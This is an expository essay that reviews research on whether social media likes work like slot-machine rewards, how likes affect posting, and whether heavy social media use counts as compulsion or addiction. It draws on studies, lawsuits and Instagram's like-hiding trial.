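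SARA, a health app that encourages people to report data related to their substance use, has a deliberately programmed reward schedule. *Translating Behavioral Theory into Technological Interventions* (2020) describes how its designers chose when to reward users with virtual fish. They knew that a variable schedule can sustain as much behaviour as a fixed one with fewer rewards, but they chose a fast, fixed schedule because they did not know how much users would value a fish, and a reward of little value has to come often. However, people can tire of frequent rewards. A platform that wanted to calibrate likes would face a similar problem, although it would have far more data to solve it with.

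The best-known accusation that an app deliberately times likes to keep people checking dates from January 2018. Matt Mayberry, who worked at a California startup called Dopamine Labs, told the *Globe and Mail* that Instagram was known in the industry to withhold likes from people who didn't use the app enough, so that they would be disappointed and keep checking. Quartz traced the story to that one remark. After the claim spread on Twitter, Mike Krieger, Instagram's chief technology officer, replied "we don't do this" (Capital FM, 2018). He attributed the delays to replication lag, the time that separate copies of the data take to match, and to an effort to avoid sending people too many notifications.

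Mayberry offered no documents, and Krieger had an obvious interest in denying it, so neither statement is strong evidence. The effect of batching is also unclear, because one notification announcing six likes interrupts Hanna once instead of six times but may be more exciting. Holding likes back might not make people check more, since animals on interval schedules generally respond less when rewards become scarcer. It would increase checking only if disappointment brought people back faster than the empty checks put them off.

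Massachusetts has made a similar accusation against Meta, Instagram's owner. The state alleges that Instagram mixes rewarding notifications unpredictably with neutral ones and adds a deliberate delay when a user refreshes the feed, according to PPC Land's *Massachusetts top court rules Meta can't hide behind Section 230*. The delay would be the stronger evidence if the state can prove it, because a pause with no technical purpose closely resembles a slot machine's spinning reels. CP24's *Meta must face youth addiction lawsuit by Massachusetts, court rules* (2026) reported that the state's highest court ruled in April 2026 that the lawsuit can proceed. The judges were "accepting as true the allegations of the complaint", in a passage that the Harvard website TagTeam reproduces, and did not find that Meta had done these things.

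There is better evidence of intent for the dating app Tinder. *Citizens Versus the Internet* (Kozyreva, Lewandowsky and Hertwig, 2020) reports that one of Tinder's founders acknowledged that behaviourist psychology had inspired its algorithms. This shows where the idea came from, but not which reward schedule the app uses.

Niazi's 2026 review concludes that no direct evidence establishes that recommender systems use a variable-ratio schedule. Niazi accepts that social media feedback varies enough to keep people motivated, but says that calling it a calibrated schedule would require design evidence that companies have not published. Two published formulas point to a different aim, and neither gives credit for surprise. X's formula ranks posts by the responses they are likely to draw. The one in *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems* (2019) gives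 credit for clicks, for how far and how long people browse, and for how soon they return.

Software of the 2019 kind could still come to work somewhat like a slot machine without any engineer planning it. If people happened to scroll further when good items came at irregular intervals, a system rewarded for scrolling might learn to space them that way. This is plausible but so far unconfirmed.

The behavioural argument also doesn't depend on anyone having designed the rewards. An angler casting into a lake is rewarded on something close to a random-ratio schedule, though nobody set it up that way. Proof that the rewards were deliberately calibrated would matter a great deal for deciding whom to blame, but much less for deciding whether unpredictable rewards keep Hanna swiping.

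### Whether unpredictability itself keeps people going

To find out, researchers would have to vary how predictable the rewards are while keeping the average the same. Otherwise, an apparent effect of unpredictability could come from larger rewards. Researchers have done this with animals, using drugs as rewards. In experiments described by Doyle and colleagues, monkeys could earn the same dose of cocaine from two levers, one requiring a fixed number of presses and the other a variable number with the same average. When the average was 30 presses, two of four monkeys reliably preferred the variable lever. At 100, five of seven did, and at 200 all six did, though the doses and timing also differed between the 30-press experiment and the later ones.

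Unpredictability therefore mattered, and it mattered most when the drug took many presses to earn. The pattern was similar but weaker for food. When monkeys chose between food and cocaine, varying the number of presses required for food led them to choose it more often at 200 presses but not at 100. In another experiment, varying the number required for cocaine made it more attractive only when food also took a fairly large number of presses.

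A likely reason is that rewards on a variable schedule sometimes come very quickly, and animals are impatient. Suppose a reward delayed by D seconds is worth 1/(1 + kD), where k measures impatience, and the choice is between a certain wait of 20 seconds and an even chance of 2 or 38 seconds. If k is 0.1, a ten-second delay halves the reward's value, and the certain wait is worth 0.33 and the gamble 0.52. If k is 0.001, halving the value takes about 17 minutes, and the two are worth 0.980 and 0.981. Unpredictable timing would therefore make the reward much more attractive to someone with the first level of impatience and barely more attractive to someone with the second.

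These results do not favour the usual comparison of social media to slot machines. Swiping takes almost no effort, so making the number of swipes unpredictable may add little to its appeal. Unpredictability might matter more for posting, which takes the most effort but is least like playing a slot machine. One result does support the critics. When every dose took 30 presses, all four monkeys preferred doses that varied in size to a fixed dose with the same average, and videos also vary in quality. But these experiments tested only a handful of monkeys working for cocaine, so they are weak evidence about people watching videos.

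No published experiment seems to have made this comparison with likes or a feed. An experiment on swiping would be fairly simple. Everyone would get the same videos, a tenth of them chosen to suit the viewer. For half the participants, every tenth video would be one of the chosen ones, and for the other half, the chosen videos would appear at random. The first group would need enough practice to notice the pattern, and everyone would be free to stop whenever they wanted.

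The experiment with controlled likes described earlier would be enough to study posting, but studying how often people check an app needs a different design. *Orbital Frontal Cortex Projections to Secondary Motor Cortex Mediate Exploitation* offers a model. Its experiment put 48 mice on three schedules with the same average time to reward: food became available with certainty every 60 seconds, with a 50% chance every 30 seconds, or with a 10% chance every 6 seconds. An app could similarly turn off notifications, release a day's likes every hour on the hour to some consenting users and at random moments to others, and count how often each group checked.

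Researchers should also ask participants beforehand when they plan to stop. If random placement made people swipe more but they still stopped when they had planned to, unpredictability would make a feed more absorbing without making it compulsive. If it made them continue past that point, the slot-machine comparison would have the support it now lacks. If the order of the videos made no difference, anyone trying to make feeds easier to put down would do better to look at their speed and how little effort each swipe takes.

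## Whether likes make people post more

If likes work as rewards, Hanna should post again sooner when her recent posts got many likes and wait longer when they got few. Researchers can check this because platforms record when each photograph went up and how many likes it got. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) tested it in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, which took a theory of how fast rats press levers for food and applied it to people posting pictures.

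### A model of when to post

In the model, the user decides only how long to wait before the next post. Posting again quickly takes effort, since Hanna needs another shopfront. But waiting means missing likes she could have been collecting, and she misses more when likes have been coming in fast.

After each post, the model subtracts both costs from the likes received:

δ = R − C/τ − R̄τ

R is the number of likes, τ is the wait between posts, and C is how much effort posting takes for this person. R̄ is the person's running estimate of their average reward per day, after subtracting effort. The result, δ, is a prediction error, measured here against the person's usual return.

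Suppose C is 8 and R̄ is 2. Measured in likes, Hanna's total loss is 8 + 2 = 10 for a one-day wait, 4 + 4 = 8 for a two-day wait, and 2 + 8 = 10 for a four-day wait, so two days is best. If R̄ rises to 8, the best wait falls to one day. The best wait is the square root of C/R̄, so the average reward has to quadruple to halve it.

Hanna doesn't know the best wait, so she finds it by trial and error. Each actual wait varies randomly around an average, and two rules apply after every post:

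Policy ← Policy + α × Δτ × δ

R̄ ← R̄ + α × δ

Policy sets the average wait on a logarithmic scale, α is the learning rate, and Δτ is the change from the previous wait. Say Hanna waits four days instead of two and her photograph gets 14 likes, so δ is 14 − 2 − 8 = 4. If α is 0.01, her average wait grows by about 8%, because waiting longer seemed to bring a better result. If the photograph had got only 6 likes, δ would have been −4 and her average wait would have shrunk by about 8%. The second rule works more slowly, over many posts. A run of good results raises the average reward, R̄, so she gives up more by waiting and her waits get shorter.

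Like the simpler learning rule, these equations do not make unpredictable likes more attractive than steady ones with the same average. Evidence for the model therefore supports the idea that likes reinforce posting, but not the idea that they work like a slot machine.

### How well the model describes people

Lindström and colleagues fitted the model to 1,046,857 posts by 4,168 people. About half were Instagram users, and the rest posted pictures on forums about men's fashion, women's fashion or gardening. For about 70% of the Instagram users, the learning model did better than a rival model that assumed each person posts at a fixed average pace regardless of likes. Instagram users waited about 18% less time between posts, a difference of roughly eight hours, when the estimated reward rate was high than when it was low. On the forums, the difference ranged from 8% to 18%.

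This comparison favours a model that lets the pace of posting change, even if likes don't cause the changes, because someone who posts a lot on holiday and little at work has no fixed pace. The researchers also estimated each person's reward rate by fitting the model to the same waits that they then used it to explain. More reassuringly, in a separate analysis that did not rely on the model, past likes helped to predict the next wait better than earlier waits alone could.

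Lindström and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether likes cause people to post more. They let 176 people post memes (typically a funny picture with a caption) as often as they wanted for 25 minutes. The likes seemed to come from other participants, but the researchers set the numbers. Each post got 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other, and the order varied. People waited 10.9% longer between posts when they got fewer likes. They posted about 12 or 13 times each, or roughly once every two minutes, so the difference was perhaps 13 seconds per post.

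This is the best evidence that likes cause people to post, though it comes from a single short experiment with strangers' memes. It also separates the effect of the average number of likes from the effect of their unpredictability, which critics often merge. Likes varied equally in both halves of the experiment, so the difference came from the average.

The strength of Sean Parker's "social-validation feedback loop", in which likes produce posts that bring more likes, depends on how much likes affect posting. On Instagram, each 1% rise in the estimated reward rate was associated with a roughly 0.34% shorter wait between posts. Suppose likes caused all of this, and Hanna's photographs start getting 10% more likes each. She would post about 3.4% more often, which would bring in more likes and speed her up a little more. But each increase would be only about a third as large as the one before,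 so the loop would fade and her posting would level off roughly 5% above where it started.

People also differ in how much they respond to likes. Lindström and colleagues sorted users into four groups, one of which hardly responded. Instagram users with many followers seemed to get less out of each like, as if they had got used to likes.

### Teenagers and adults

Much of the worry about likes concerns teenagers. In *Youths’ sensitivity to social media feedback*, da Silva Pinho, Céspedes Izquierdo and colleagues (2024) applied the same model to the Instagram histories of 7,718 adolescents (estimated ages 13 to 19) and 8,895 adults in their thirties. The adolescents' average learning rate was 44% higher, but individuals varied so widely that the standardised difference was only 0.08. If learning rates followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen adolescent would have a higher rate than a randomly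 chosen adult about 52% of the time.

The adolescents also received about twice as many likes per post as the adults (208 against 97) but posted less often, every 2.2 days on average compared with every 1.3 days for the adults. Things other than likes clearly have a large influence on how often people post.

In a second study, 92 adolescents and young adults aged 16 to 20 and 102 adults aged 30 to 40 posted ready-made memes in an imitation of Instagram. Each post got between 28 and 34 likes for the first seven minutes, then between 6 and 18 for the next seven. After the drop, the younger group's mood fell by about 6 points on a 100-point scale and the older group's by about 3. But everyone got the higher number of likes first, so boredom may explain part of the fall. It may also explain the age difference, if the younger participants got bored sooner.

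The experiment did not replicate the earlier result on posting. da Silva Pinho and colleagues report no difference in posting speed between conditions and age groups, although the statistic they give tests only whether the two age groups reacted differently. Likes may affect how people feel without much changing how often they post, and the effect on feelings could still be a good reason to hide likes from a fifteen-year-old.

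In the third study, researchers looked for brain regions whose volume helped to predict how strongly 96 people aged 18 to 24 responded to likes. Several did, including the amygdala, which is involved in emotion. Its volume also helped to predict social anxiety and problematic social media use. The study was exploratory and cannot show whether likes had changed anyone's brain. The estimates of people's learning rates were also unreliable. When the researchers simulated users with known learning rates and tried to recover those rates from the simulated posts, the estimates correlated with the true values at only 0.18. Such estimates may be adequate for comparing the averages of thousands of people, but they are a poor basis for ranking 96 individuals.

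### The mixed results from Twitter

In *The Reinforcement Effect of Social Media Likes in Depression* (July 2026), Mirea, Chen and colleagues analysed more than 17 million posts by 7,736 users of Twitter, now X. They asked whether people posted more the day after their posts averaged more likes, and whether this link was stronger in people with depression. It was stronger in all three of their datasets, which was the paper's main finding. But the overall link between likes and posting, which matters more for the charge against social media, was positive in the first dataset, indistinguishable from zero in the second and negative in the third.

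| Dataset | Measure of depression | Overall link between likes and next-day posts | Additional link with depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,046 users, found through their posts or at random | Said on Twitter that they had a diagnosis | +0.030 | +0.013 |
| 601 users, recruited through Twitter advertisements | One question about the past four weeks | +0.006 (not significant) | +0.026 |
| 1,089 users, recruited mostly through a crowdsourcing site | A standard questionnaire | −0.017 | +0.008 |

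These figures compare each user's days with that user's average and control for how much the user posted the day before. Without those controls, the link was positive in the second dataset too.

All the numbers are tiny. They are in standard deviations, a common measure of how much something varies. The largest overall link, 0.030, means that when a user's likes were one standard deviation above normal, the next day's posts were 0.03 standard deviations above normal. If Hanna's daily posts had a standard deviation of 3, that would be 0.09 extra posts, or about one for every eleven days with that many likes. (This ignores the researchers' logarithmic scale.) By a rough estimate, likes would account for less than a thousandth of the day-to-day variation in her posting.

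In the third dataset, the link was still negative for someone one standard deviation more depressed than average (about −0.017 + 0.008 = −0.009). It reached zero only for someone about two standard deviations above average, or roughly the most depressed 2%. For nearly everyone else in that dataset, being "more reinforced by likes" meant being less put off by them. Mirea and colleagues suggest the link may have been negative because likes reinforced posting less in people who generally got few of them.

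The link with depression is somewhat fragile. In the second dataset, it disappeared when the researchers used the full five-point answer instead of dividing people into two groups. In the third, it was not significant when they used a doctor's diagnosis. For retweets, another sign of approval, the link appeared in only one dataset.

In the third dataset, people with more compulsive symptoms and intrusive thoughts did not respond reliably more to likes. They posted at a steadier pace from day to day, but that link did not hold after further controls were added.

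In *Do Likes Reinforce Depression?*, an accompanying editorial, Huys and Orben view the findings with more concern. They point out that a loss of interest in most things, combined with a stronger response to likes, is what one would expect if likes were addictive. They add that Mirea and colleagues did not measure addiction, and that another recent study did not find the usual cognitive signs of addiction in social media use.

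The editorial is less convincing about whether depression or sensitivity to likes came first. Huys and Orben think the time lag suggests that existing depression made people more sensitive to likes, though they allow for other explanations. But the lag was between likes and posts, and Mirea and colleagues say they don't know when anyone's symptoms began. Huys and Orben themselves cite a preprint in which sensitivity to likes predicted a later decline in mental health, and not the other way round.

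### People who post out of habit

The evidence suggests that the heaviest posters respond less to likes than lighter posters do, whereas one might expect the opposite if likes drove people to post compulsively. Anderson and Wood (2023), in *Social Motivations' Limited Influence on Habitual Behavior*, followed 121 Facebook users for a week. Assistants checked for new reactions about every fifteen minutes during the day, so the researchers knew which likes had arrived before the next post.

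People with weak posting habits tended to post again sooner after a post that drew more likes and hearts. People with strong habits showed no reliable change in how soon they posted again. Even so, by their own account, they cared about feedback at least as much as people with weak habits did, and they predicted that they would post more after getting it.

The study was small, and participants' posts drew only about three positive reactions each. The researchers measured habit mainly by asking people whether they posted automatically or without thinking. When they used past posting frequency instead, the two groups still differed, but the infrequent posters' response was no longer statistically significant on its own. Anderson and Wood found the same pattern when they reanalysed the Instagram data that Lindström and colleagues had used, though the effect was very small. They also examined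 a 2007 redesign of Facebook that made friends' posts more prominent. Occasional posters became more active afterwards, while the new layout disrupted frequent users' posting.

Defenders of the dopamine-loop explanation can reasonably reply that likes may have built the habit of posting, and that a habit can outlast its reward. A week of observation cannot rule this out. But if they are right, removing likes would probably have the least effect on the people who post most.

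*A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* (Turner, Gunschera and colleagues, 2026) treats the time between posts as partly a response to recent likes and partly a repetition of the person's recent pace. This combined model fitted data from 2,696 Twitter users better than likes or repetition alone, and better than the model of Lindström and colleagues. When a post got more likes than the user's recent average, the next one came slightly sooner, again by about 0.03 standard deviations. Frequent posters relied more on repetition, although they did not learn from likes more slowly overall. Neither tendency was related to how happy people said they were.

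In this model, "habit" means only that a person posts at a steady pace that does not depend much on likes. A café that posts its lunch menu every day at noon, whether or not anyone likes it, would look strongly habitual. The model cannot show that a person posts automatically, let alone against their will.

### What happened when Instagram hid the count

In 2019 Instagram announced a partial test of removing likes, a trial that hid the like counts on other people's posts from users. In May 2021 Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said that the change had less effect than the company had expected on how people felt and how much they used the app, according to Platformer's *What Instagram really learned from hiding like counts*. Some users liked it and others didn't. BNN Bloomberg's *Instagram will let users hide likes follower counts are staying* reports that some people used Instagram more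 because they felt less pressure to perform, while others used it less because they found it harder to see what was popular.

Internal documents give a slightly different account. The company called the trial Project Daisy, and *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023), a discussion paper that draws on leaked files, reports that engagement and advertising revenue fell and that likes became less important to teenagers. Instagram lost about 1% of its revenue, a measurable but small effect, so both accounts could be true. The website Screenagers quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report of an internal slide from 2020, in which employees wrote that they had seen no change in overall measures of well-being.

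Instagram eventually let users choose whether to hide like counts. Instagram (2021) said that hiding them had been "beneficial for some, and annoying to others", partly because people use the counts to see what is popular. The artist Ben Grosser, who makes tools that hide such numbers, thinks the company never gave the idea a fair chance. In *Why Instagram’s Like Hiding Saga is a PR Stunt*, he objects that most people never change a default setting, and that comment, view and follower counts stayed on the screen as substitutes.

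A more basic limitation of the trial as a test of reward is that people who posted could still see their own likes. Hanna would still have known whether her shopfront got three likes or sixty, though her audience would not. The trial therefore tested the effect of making approval less public. To test whether likes keep people posting, researchers would have to hide likes from the people who receive them, or delay them, and then follow those people's posts for months.

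### Whether responding to likes shows a loss of control

Even if likes do make people post somewhat more, that doesn't show that people have lost some control over what they do. Lindström and colleagues encourage that conclusion a little when they write that their results support the popular picture of social media as a Skinner box, but the theory they borrowed describes what an animal should do to get the most reward for its effort. A baker who makes more rye bread when it sells out and less when it goes stale is also learning from reward, as is a teacher who posts more worked examples because students say they help.

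Under the model, people post less often when posting takes more effort or brings fewer likes. Someone who kept posting at the same rate after the likes stopped, and who wished they could quit, would fit the model less well and look more like a compulsive user.

That does not make posting for likes wise, because the model takes likes as the goal and leaves out harms such as lost sleep or a neglected friend. Someone could pursue likes very efficiently and still regret it. Sensitivity to reward does not rule out addiction either, since people with drug problems often buy less when the price goes up. Lindström and colleagues accept that their data do not directly address whether heavy use is addictive. To tell ordinary learning from compulsion, researchers would need evidence of what people intend and what they recognise as harm, which timestamps do not provide.

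### What posting can say about watching

All of these studies examined people who post and excluded those who rarely do. Lindström and colleagues dropped anyone with fewer than ten posts, and Turner and colleagues required at least eighty within a year. Anderson and Wood excluded 57 people who posted nothing during the week. Someone who watches videos for two hours every night but never uploads one would not appear in any of these studies.

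For viewers, who receive no likes, a like count is mainly a clue to what is worth watching. Their reward for swiping, if there is one, is presumably the videos. *Beyond Active and Passive Social Media Use*, a dissertation on Twitter, attributes both frequent scrolling and frequent posting to habit. Turner and colleagues suggest that their model could be extended to scrolling, with items in the feed as the rewards.

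If they do, they will need to distinguish how quickly someone acts from how long they keep going. The theory behind these models explains how quickly an animal acts while it is working for a reward. Applied to Hanna in bed, it implies that when good videos come more often, she should swipe past the dull ones sooner, because she could now see more good videos in the time a dull one takes. It doesn't imply that she will stay up later, because that depends on how the next video compares with sleep, and the models of posting have no term for sleep.

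## How compulsive use differs from heavy use, habit and addiction

When Hanna is still watching videos at one in the morning, one friend might call it a habit and another an addiction. Whether each word applies depends on different facts, though people often use such words as weaker and stronger versions of the same complaint. The claim that feeds trap people depends on whether their use is compulsive, and someone can use a feed compulsively without being a heavy user or an addict.

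### Four notions and four cases

Heavy use means spending more hours on the app, or visiting it more times a day, than most people do. A habit is behaviour that a cue sets off even when the result has lost its value. Compulsive use goes against the person's own intention or continues despite harm the person recognises. Addiction is a clinical disorder. ICD-11's *Disorders due to addictive behaviours* (2025), part of the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, describes syndromes that develop from repeated rewarding behaviour and involve distress or interfere with the person's life.

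Suppose a retired teacher spends four hours a day running an online group for people learning Welsh. She means to do it, enjoys it and would choose to do it again next year. She is a heavy user, but she shows no sign of compulsion or addiction.

A student decides to leave his phone alone until noon, but gives in at ten and watches videos for twenty minutes. That is light use, but it goes against his intention. One lapse is little evidence of compulsion, but if he gives in most mornings, his use is compulsive. It need not be a habit, because habits are automatic and he may have argued with himself for an hour before picking up the phone.

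A man waiting for a lift opens Instagram without noticing. *Media mastery and digital devices*, a study of students, points out that people can use media without conscious intent and without being dependent on it. His behaviour is probably a habit, and it isn't compulsive if he doesn't mind it. To be sure it is a habit, we would need to know whether he would still open the app if it had nothing new for him.

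The hardest case is a warehouse worker who loses his job for watching videos during shifts. He may have hated the job and watched to get through the day, in which case he lost little that he valued. But if he tried to stop after each warning, and had lost his previous job the same way, addiction is a much better explanation. If he never wanted to stop and blamed his manager for the dismissal, he could still be addicted, even though his use wouldn't be compulsive as defined here. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025), the psychologist Natalia Martín-María notes that people addicted to drugs may never realise that they have a problem.

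Hanna's late nights seem to be a mild case of compulsive use.

### Building a habit through a phone app

Researchers test whether a behaviour is a habit by making its reward worthless and seeing whether the behaviour continues. A rat that has pressed a lever for long enough will keep pressing for food it no longer wants. Experimenters have found it surprisingly hard to show that longer practice has this effect on people. Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023), in *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, suspected that this was partly because participants in laboratories sit in an unfamiliar room, practise for a short time and cannot leave to do something else.

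Gera and colleagues therefore put their experiment on people's own phones. Participants could open an app at any hour to look for gold on a distant planet. Each visit took eight to ten seconds and cost one unit of gold, and about one visit in three yielded 15 units, which the researchers later exchanged for money. The gold had to fit in a warehouse. On the third day for one group, and on the tenth for two others, the app displayed a notice that the warehouse was full. For the rest of that day, any gold participants found was worthless, and each visit lost them a little money.

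Most people adjusted. According to the study's statistical model, visits fell to about 12% of the previous day's level in the group with three days' practice, and to 23% and 28% in the groups with ten days' practice. So a week's extra practice roughly doubled the share of pointless visits, as one would expect if the visits were turning into a habit.

The evidence for individuals is less clear. Scores for how far each person had adjusted averaged about the same after short and long practice (0.47 and 0.45, where 1 means no habitual visits). A further analysis suggested that the long-practice groups contained two kinds of people, flexible and habitual. The researchers required at least five visits a day, so some participants may have had a sensible reason to keep opening the app.

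The method would work on a real feed. A platform could tell consenting users that nothing new would appear until tomorrow, then count how often they opened the app anyway. If Hanna opened it nine times, she would have a habit. The researchers would also have to ask whether she had been trying not to open it to find out whether the habit was compulsive.

### What the diagnostic manuals recognise

Neither of the main diagnostic manuals lists social media addiction. The psychiatrist Satel points out in *Can You Really Be 'Addicted' to Social Media?* that gambling disorder is the only behavioural addiction among the full diagnoses in the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's manual. The manual puts internet gaming disorder in a separate section for conditions that need further study (Psychiatric News, 2022). But the association's web page *What is technology addiction* describes "social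 media addiction" as an obsessive need to check and update social media that often causes problems in functioning.

ICD-11 recognises gambling disorder and gaming disorder, and has a further category for other specified addictive behaviours. According to Kuntz (2026) in *Engineered Addiction*, Marc Potenza, an addiction psychiatrist at Yale, thinks doctors could potentially use this category for problematic social media use.

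Even clear proof that some people use social media compulsively would not settle whether that use is an addiction. Billieux, Fineberg and colleagues explain in *Disorders Due to Addictive Behaviors and Impulse Control Disorders* that ICD-11 groups compulsive sexual behaviour with kleptomania and pyromania, as an impulse control disorder, rather than with the addictions.

### Why estimates run from under 1% to almost 30%

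Without an agreed diagnosis, researchers mostly rely on questionnaires. The most popular is the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale, which asks about six symptoms:

- thinking about social media a great deal
- needing more and more of it
- using it to escape bad feelings
- trying to cut down and failing
- feeling distressed when unable to use it
- using it so much that work or studies suffer

People answer each question on a scale from 1 (very rarely) to 5 (very often). Only the questions about failing to cut down and harm to work or studies directly concern compulsive use.

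The share of people who count as addicted depends heavily on the rule researchers use to classify them. In *Heterogeneity of Prevalence of Social Media Addiction Across Multiple Classification Schemes*, Cheng, Ebrahimi and Luk (2022) gave a social media addiction scale to 573 British and 474 American adults, then applied four common rules to the same answers.

| Rule for counting someone as addicted | UK | US |
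|---|---|---|
| All six symptoms rated 4 or 5 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| At least four symptoms rated 4 or 5 | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| All six symptoms rated 3 or higher | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| At least four symptoms rated 3 or higher | 15.0% | 11.0% |

Cheng and colleagues prefer the loosest rule because it best matches the groups that a statistical analysis found in the answers. But those groups came from the same six questions, so the match shows that some people give high answers to most of them, not that those people are ill. People in the high group were also more often depressed or anxious, but the survey cannot show which came first.

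The analysis also found a middle group, 33% of the British sample and 29% of the American. These people often thought about social media, wanted more of it and used it to improve their mood. But they seldom reported failed attempts to cut down, distress without it or harm to their work, so many of them may simply be keen users.

Other researchers add up the answers and treat a total of 18 out of 30 as a sign of raised risk. *Examining the relationship between problematic social media use and caffeine use disorder* uses this threshold but acknowledges that nobody has established a universally valid one. Someone who answered 5 to the first three questions and 1 to the rest would reach 18 even though they very rarely failed to cut down, felt distressed or neglected work. *Bullying, cyberbullying, and social network addiction among adolescents* uses a different scale in Omani schools and puts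 pupils in its "high social network addiction group" if they score at or above the sample's 75th percentile. About a quarter of any sample would qualify, however little its members used social media. The study warns that this is not a diagnosis.

Estimates also depend on who is sampled. About 25% of the British respondents aged 18 to 34 counted as addicted by the loosest of the four rules, compared with 7% of those aged 50 to 65. Surveys of students therefore tend to produce high figures. Xue, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical activity and social media addiction*, cite a pooled estimate of 18.4% from 51 studies of university students, and a Singaporean survey that classed 29.5% of respondents as at risk. Recruitment can raise the figures further. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The association between fear of missing out and social media addiction*, recruited their Chinese students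 through chat groups and campus social media, where someone who had given up social media would be less likely to see the invitation.

In Anderson and Wood's survey of 380 American Instagram users, 18% at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted, but only 2% had symptoms that suggested a risk of addiction, according to Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025). The 2% depends on a cut-off, like every other figure here, and the participants' average age was 44. But people do use the word "addicted" loosely. In *Exploring the psychological dynamics of intensive smartphone use among university students*, a 23-year-old calls herself addicted to her smartphone because she is "constantly worried about keeping it charged".

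### Testing TikTok users for signs of addiction

Questionnaires modelled on drug addiction tend to produce results that look like drug addiction. In *Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?*, Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of addiction in people's behaviour instead. They ran two preregistered experiments, with hypotheses and planned analyses recorded in advance, to test two predictions from addiction research. The first is that addicts want the reward more without liking it more, and the second is that they keep pursuing it after it has lost value.

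In the first experiment, 95 people aged 18 to 27 came to a laboratory in Cambridge twice, about a week apart. They clicked a mouse to earn points towards time on TikTok in one session and Netflix in the other. Each offer combined 2 to 5 points with a level of effort, from 30% of the person's top clicking speed for 8 seconds to 90% for 17 seconds. Anyone who refused an offer waited for the same length of time and got one point. Participants believed that more points would let them spend more of a ten-minute break on TikTok or Netflix and less of it reading magazines, but the split was the same for everyone. During the break, they rated how pleasant they found it.

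The researchers then fitted a model to each person's choices:

value = (r × points) − (c × effort²)

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + value))

Here r and c measure how much the person cares about points and effort, and b measures their readiness to accept offers whatever the terms. Gunschera and colleagues used b as their measure of wanting. If an offer's value is zero, someone with a b of 0 accepts it half the time, and someone with a b of 1 accepts it 73% of the time.

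The second experiment took place online with 235 people aged 18 to 35. Of these, 122 had agreed with the statement "I feel addicted to TikTok" and 113 had disagreed. Everyone worked for ordinary TikTok in one block and for a grey, silent version in the other. Taking away the colour and sound made TikTok much less pleasant, by about one standard deviation.

The study reports its results as Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A factor of 1 means both predict the data equally well, and researchers usually regard anything below 3 as weak evidence.

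| Comparison | What the data favour | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting, TikTok and Netflix | No difference, by 2.9 to 1 | Weak |
| Wanting, ordinary TikTok and the grey, silent version | No difference, by 6.6 to 1 | Moderate |
| Wanting, people who feel addicted and people who don't | No difference, by 1.5 to 1 | Weak |
| Gap between wanting and liking, TikTok and Netflix | A larger gap for TikTok, by 145 to 1 | Very strong |
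| The same gap, people who feel addicted and people who don't | No difference, by 3.6 to 1 | Moderate |
| Fall in wanting when TikTok loses colour and sound, people who feel addicted and people who don't | A difference, by 1.1 to 1 | Almost none |

People liked TikTok less than Netflix but did not reliably want it more. The larger gap between wanting and liking for TikTok therefore does not show the pattern in Berridge and Robinson's theory of addiction, in which craving grows while pleasure does not. Part of the difference in liking may come from the set-up, since participants chose what to watch on Netflix and saw it on a tablet, but watched videos selected by TikTok's feed on their phones.

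People who felt addicted did not fit the theory either. They enjoyed ordinary TikTok more than the others did, and they lost more enjoyment when it turned grey and silent. The theory predicts that they would be slower than the others to lose interest in the worse version. If anything, they were quicker, and a follow-up test favoured "no slower" over the prediction by about 9 to 1. Scores on the Bergen scale were not related to wanting, the gap or the response to lost value.

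The other results are harder to interpret because people in general were just as ready to work for TikTok after it became far less pleasant. Someone convinced that TikTok is addictive could say that everyone had become insensitive to its value. A more ordinary explanation is that people prefer even grey, silent TikTok to a magazine, or that they accept offers in an experiment because the alternative is to sit and wait. But if b did not change after such a large loss of enjoyment, it may also fail to reflect real differences in wanting. Someone who wants TikTok badly might also show it by caring more about each point, which the model includes in r.

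The experiments make it unlikely that TikTok produces a much stronger general drive than Netflix, since the upper end of the plausible range for the difference is about 0.28 standard deviations. They cannot rule out a smaller difference, or that both services make people want them too much. The participants were volunteers who said they felt addicted, and few may have had problems as severe as those of clinic patients. The experiments did not test how people react to notifications, how well they resist an urge, or how they choose between TikTok and sleep.

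An earlier study did find a link between wanting and problematic use, but only when people reported their own urges. In *The roles of implicit approach motivation and explicit reward*, Wadsley and Ihssen (2022) had 411 young adults press keys to move towards or away from app logos. People were quicker to approach social media logos than logos for apps such as maps and weather. Those with the strongest tendency to do this checked social media more often, but their use was not more problematic. People who reported stronger urges did have more problematic use, but questionnaires on urges and on problematic use partly measure the same thing.

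Ihssen also worked on a study in which people tried to give up social media for a week. Ihssen told TIME that something like withdrawal should have increased their cravings, but cravings did not rise as expected. Although 87% of participants failed to stay off completely, average use fell from between three and four hours a day to 30 minutes, which suggests they had considerable control over their use, at least for a week.

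### Whether to call it addiction

Clinicians do see people whose lives have gone badly wrong. Esther Rincón, a psychologist at CEU San Pablo University in Madrid, described very serious cases to Science Media Centre Spain, including children who were failing at school. Dar Meshi, who studies social media at Michigan State University, mentions lost jobs and damaged relationships in a 2026 commentary for *Nature*, excerpted in Neuroscience News' *Is Social Media Addiction a Clinical Reality?* (2026). Psychiatrists also accept that gambling can be an addiction, though it involves no drug. Petros Levounis, a former president of the American Psychiatric Association, told Kuntz that a small group of people may be addicted to social media much as others are addicted to alcohol.

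Sceptics can reply that these people's social media use may be a symptom of their problems. Rincón says that patients rarely come in complaining of an addiction to Instagram and usually have another condition, such as anxiety or depression. That doesn't rule out addiction, because many people who drink too much are also depressed, and doctors still treat the drinking.

The gambling precedent shows only that a behavioural addiction is possible. According to Meshi, the American Psychiatric Association requires evidence that a behaviour causes real harm and has an underlying biological process, and that a diagnosis would do more good than harm. In 2013 it treated social media as part of general internet addiction, which did not meet these criteria. Researchers have learned a good deal since then, but Meshi, who is wary of the addiction label, says most of the work, including Meshi's own, is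 correlational.

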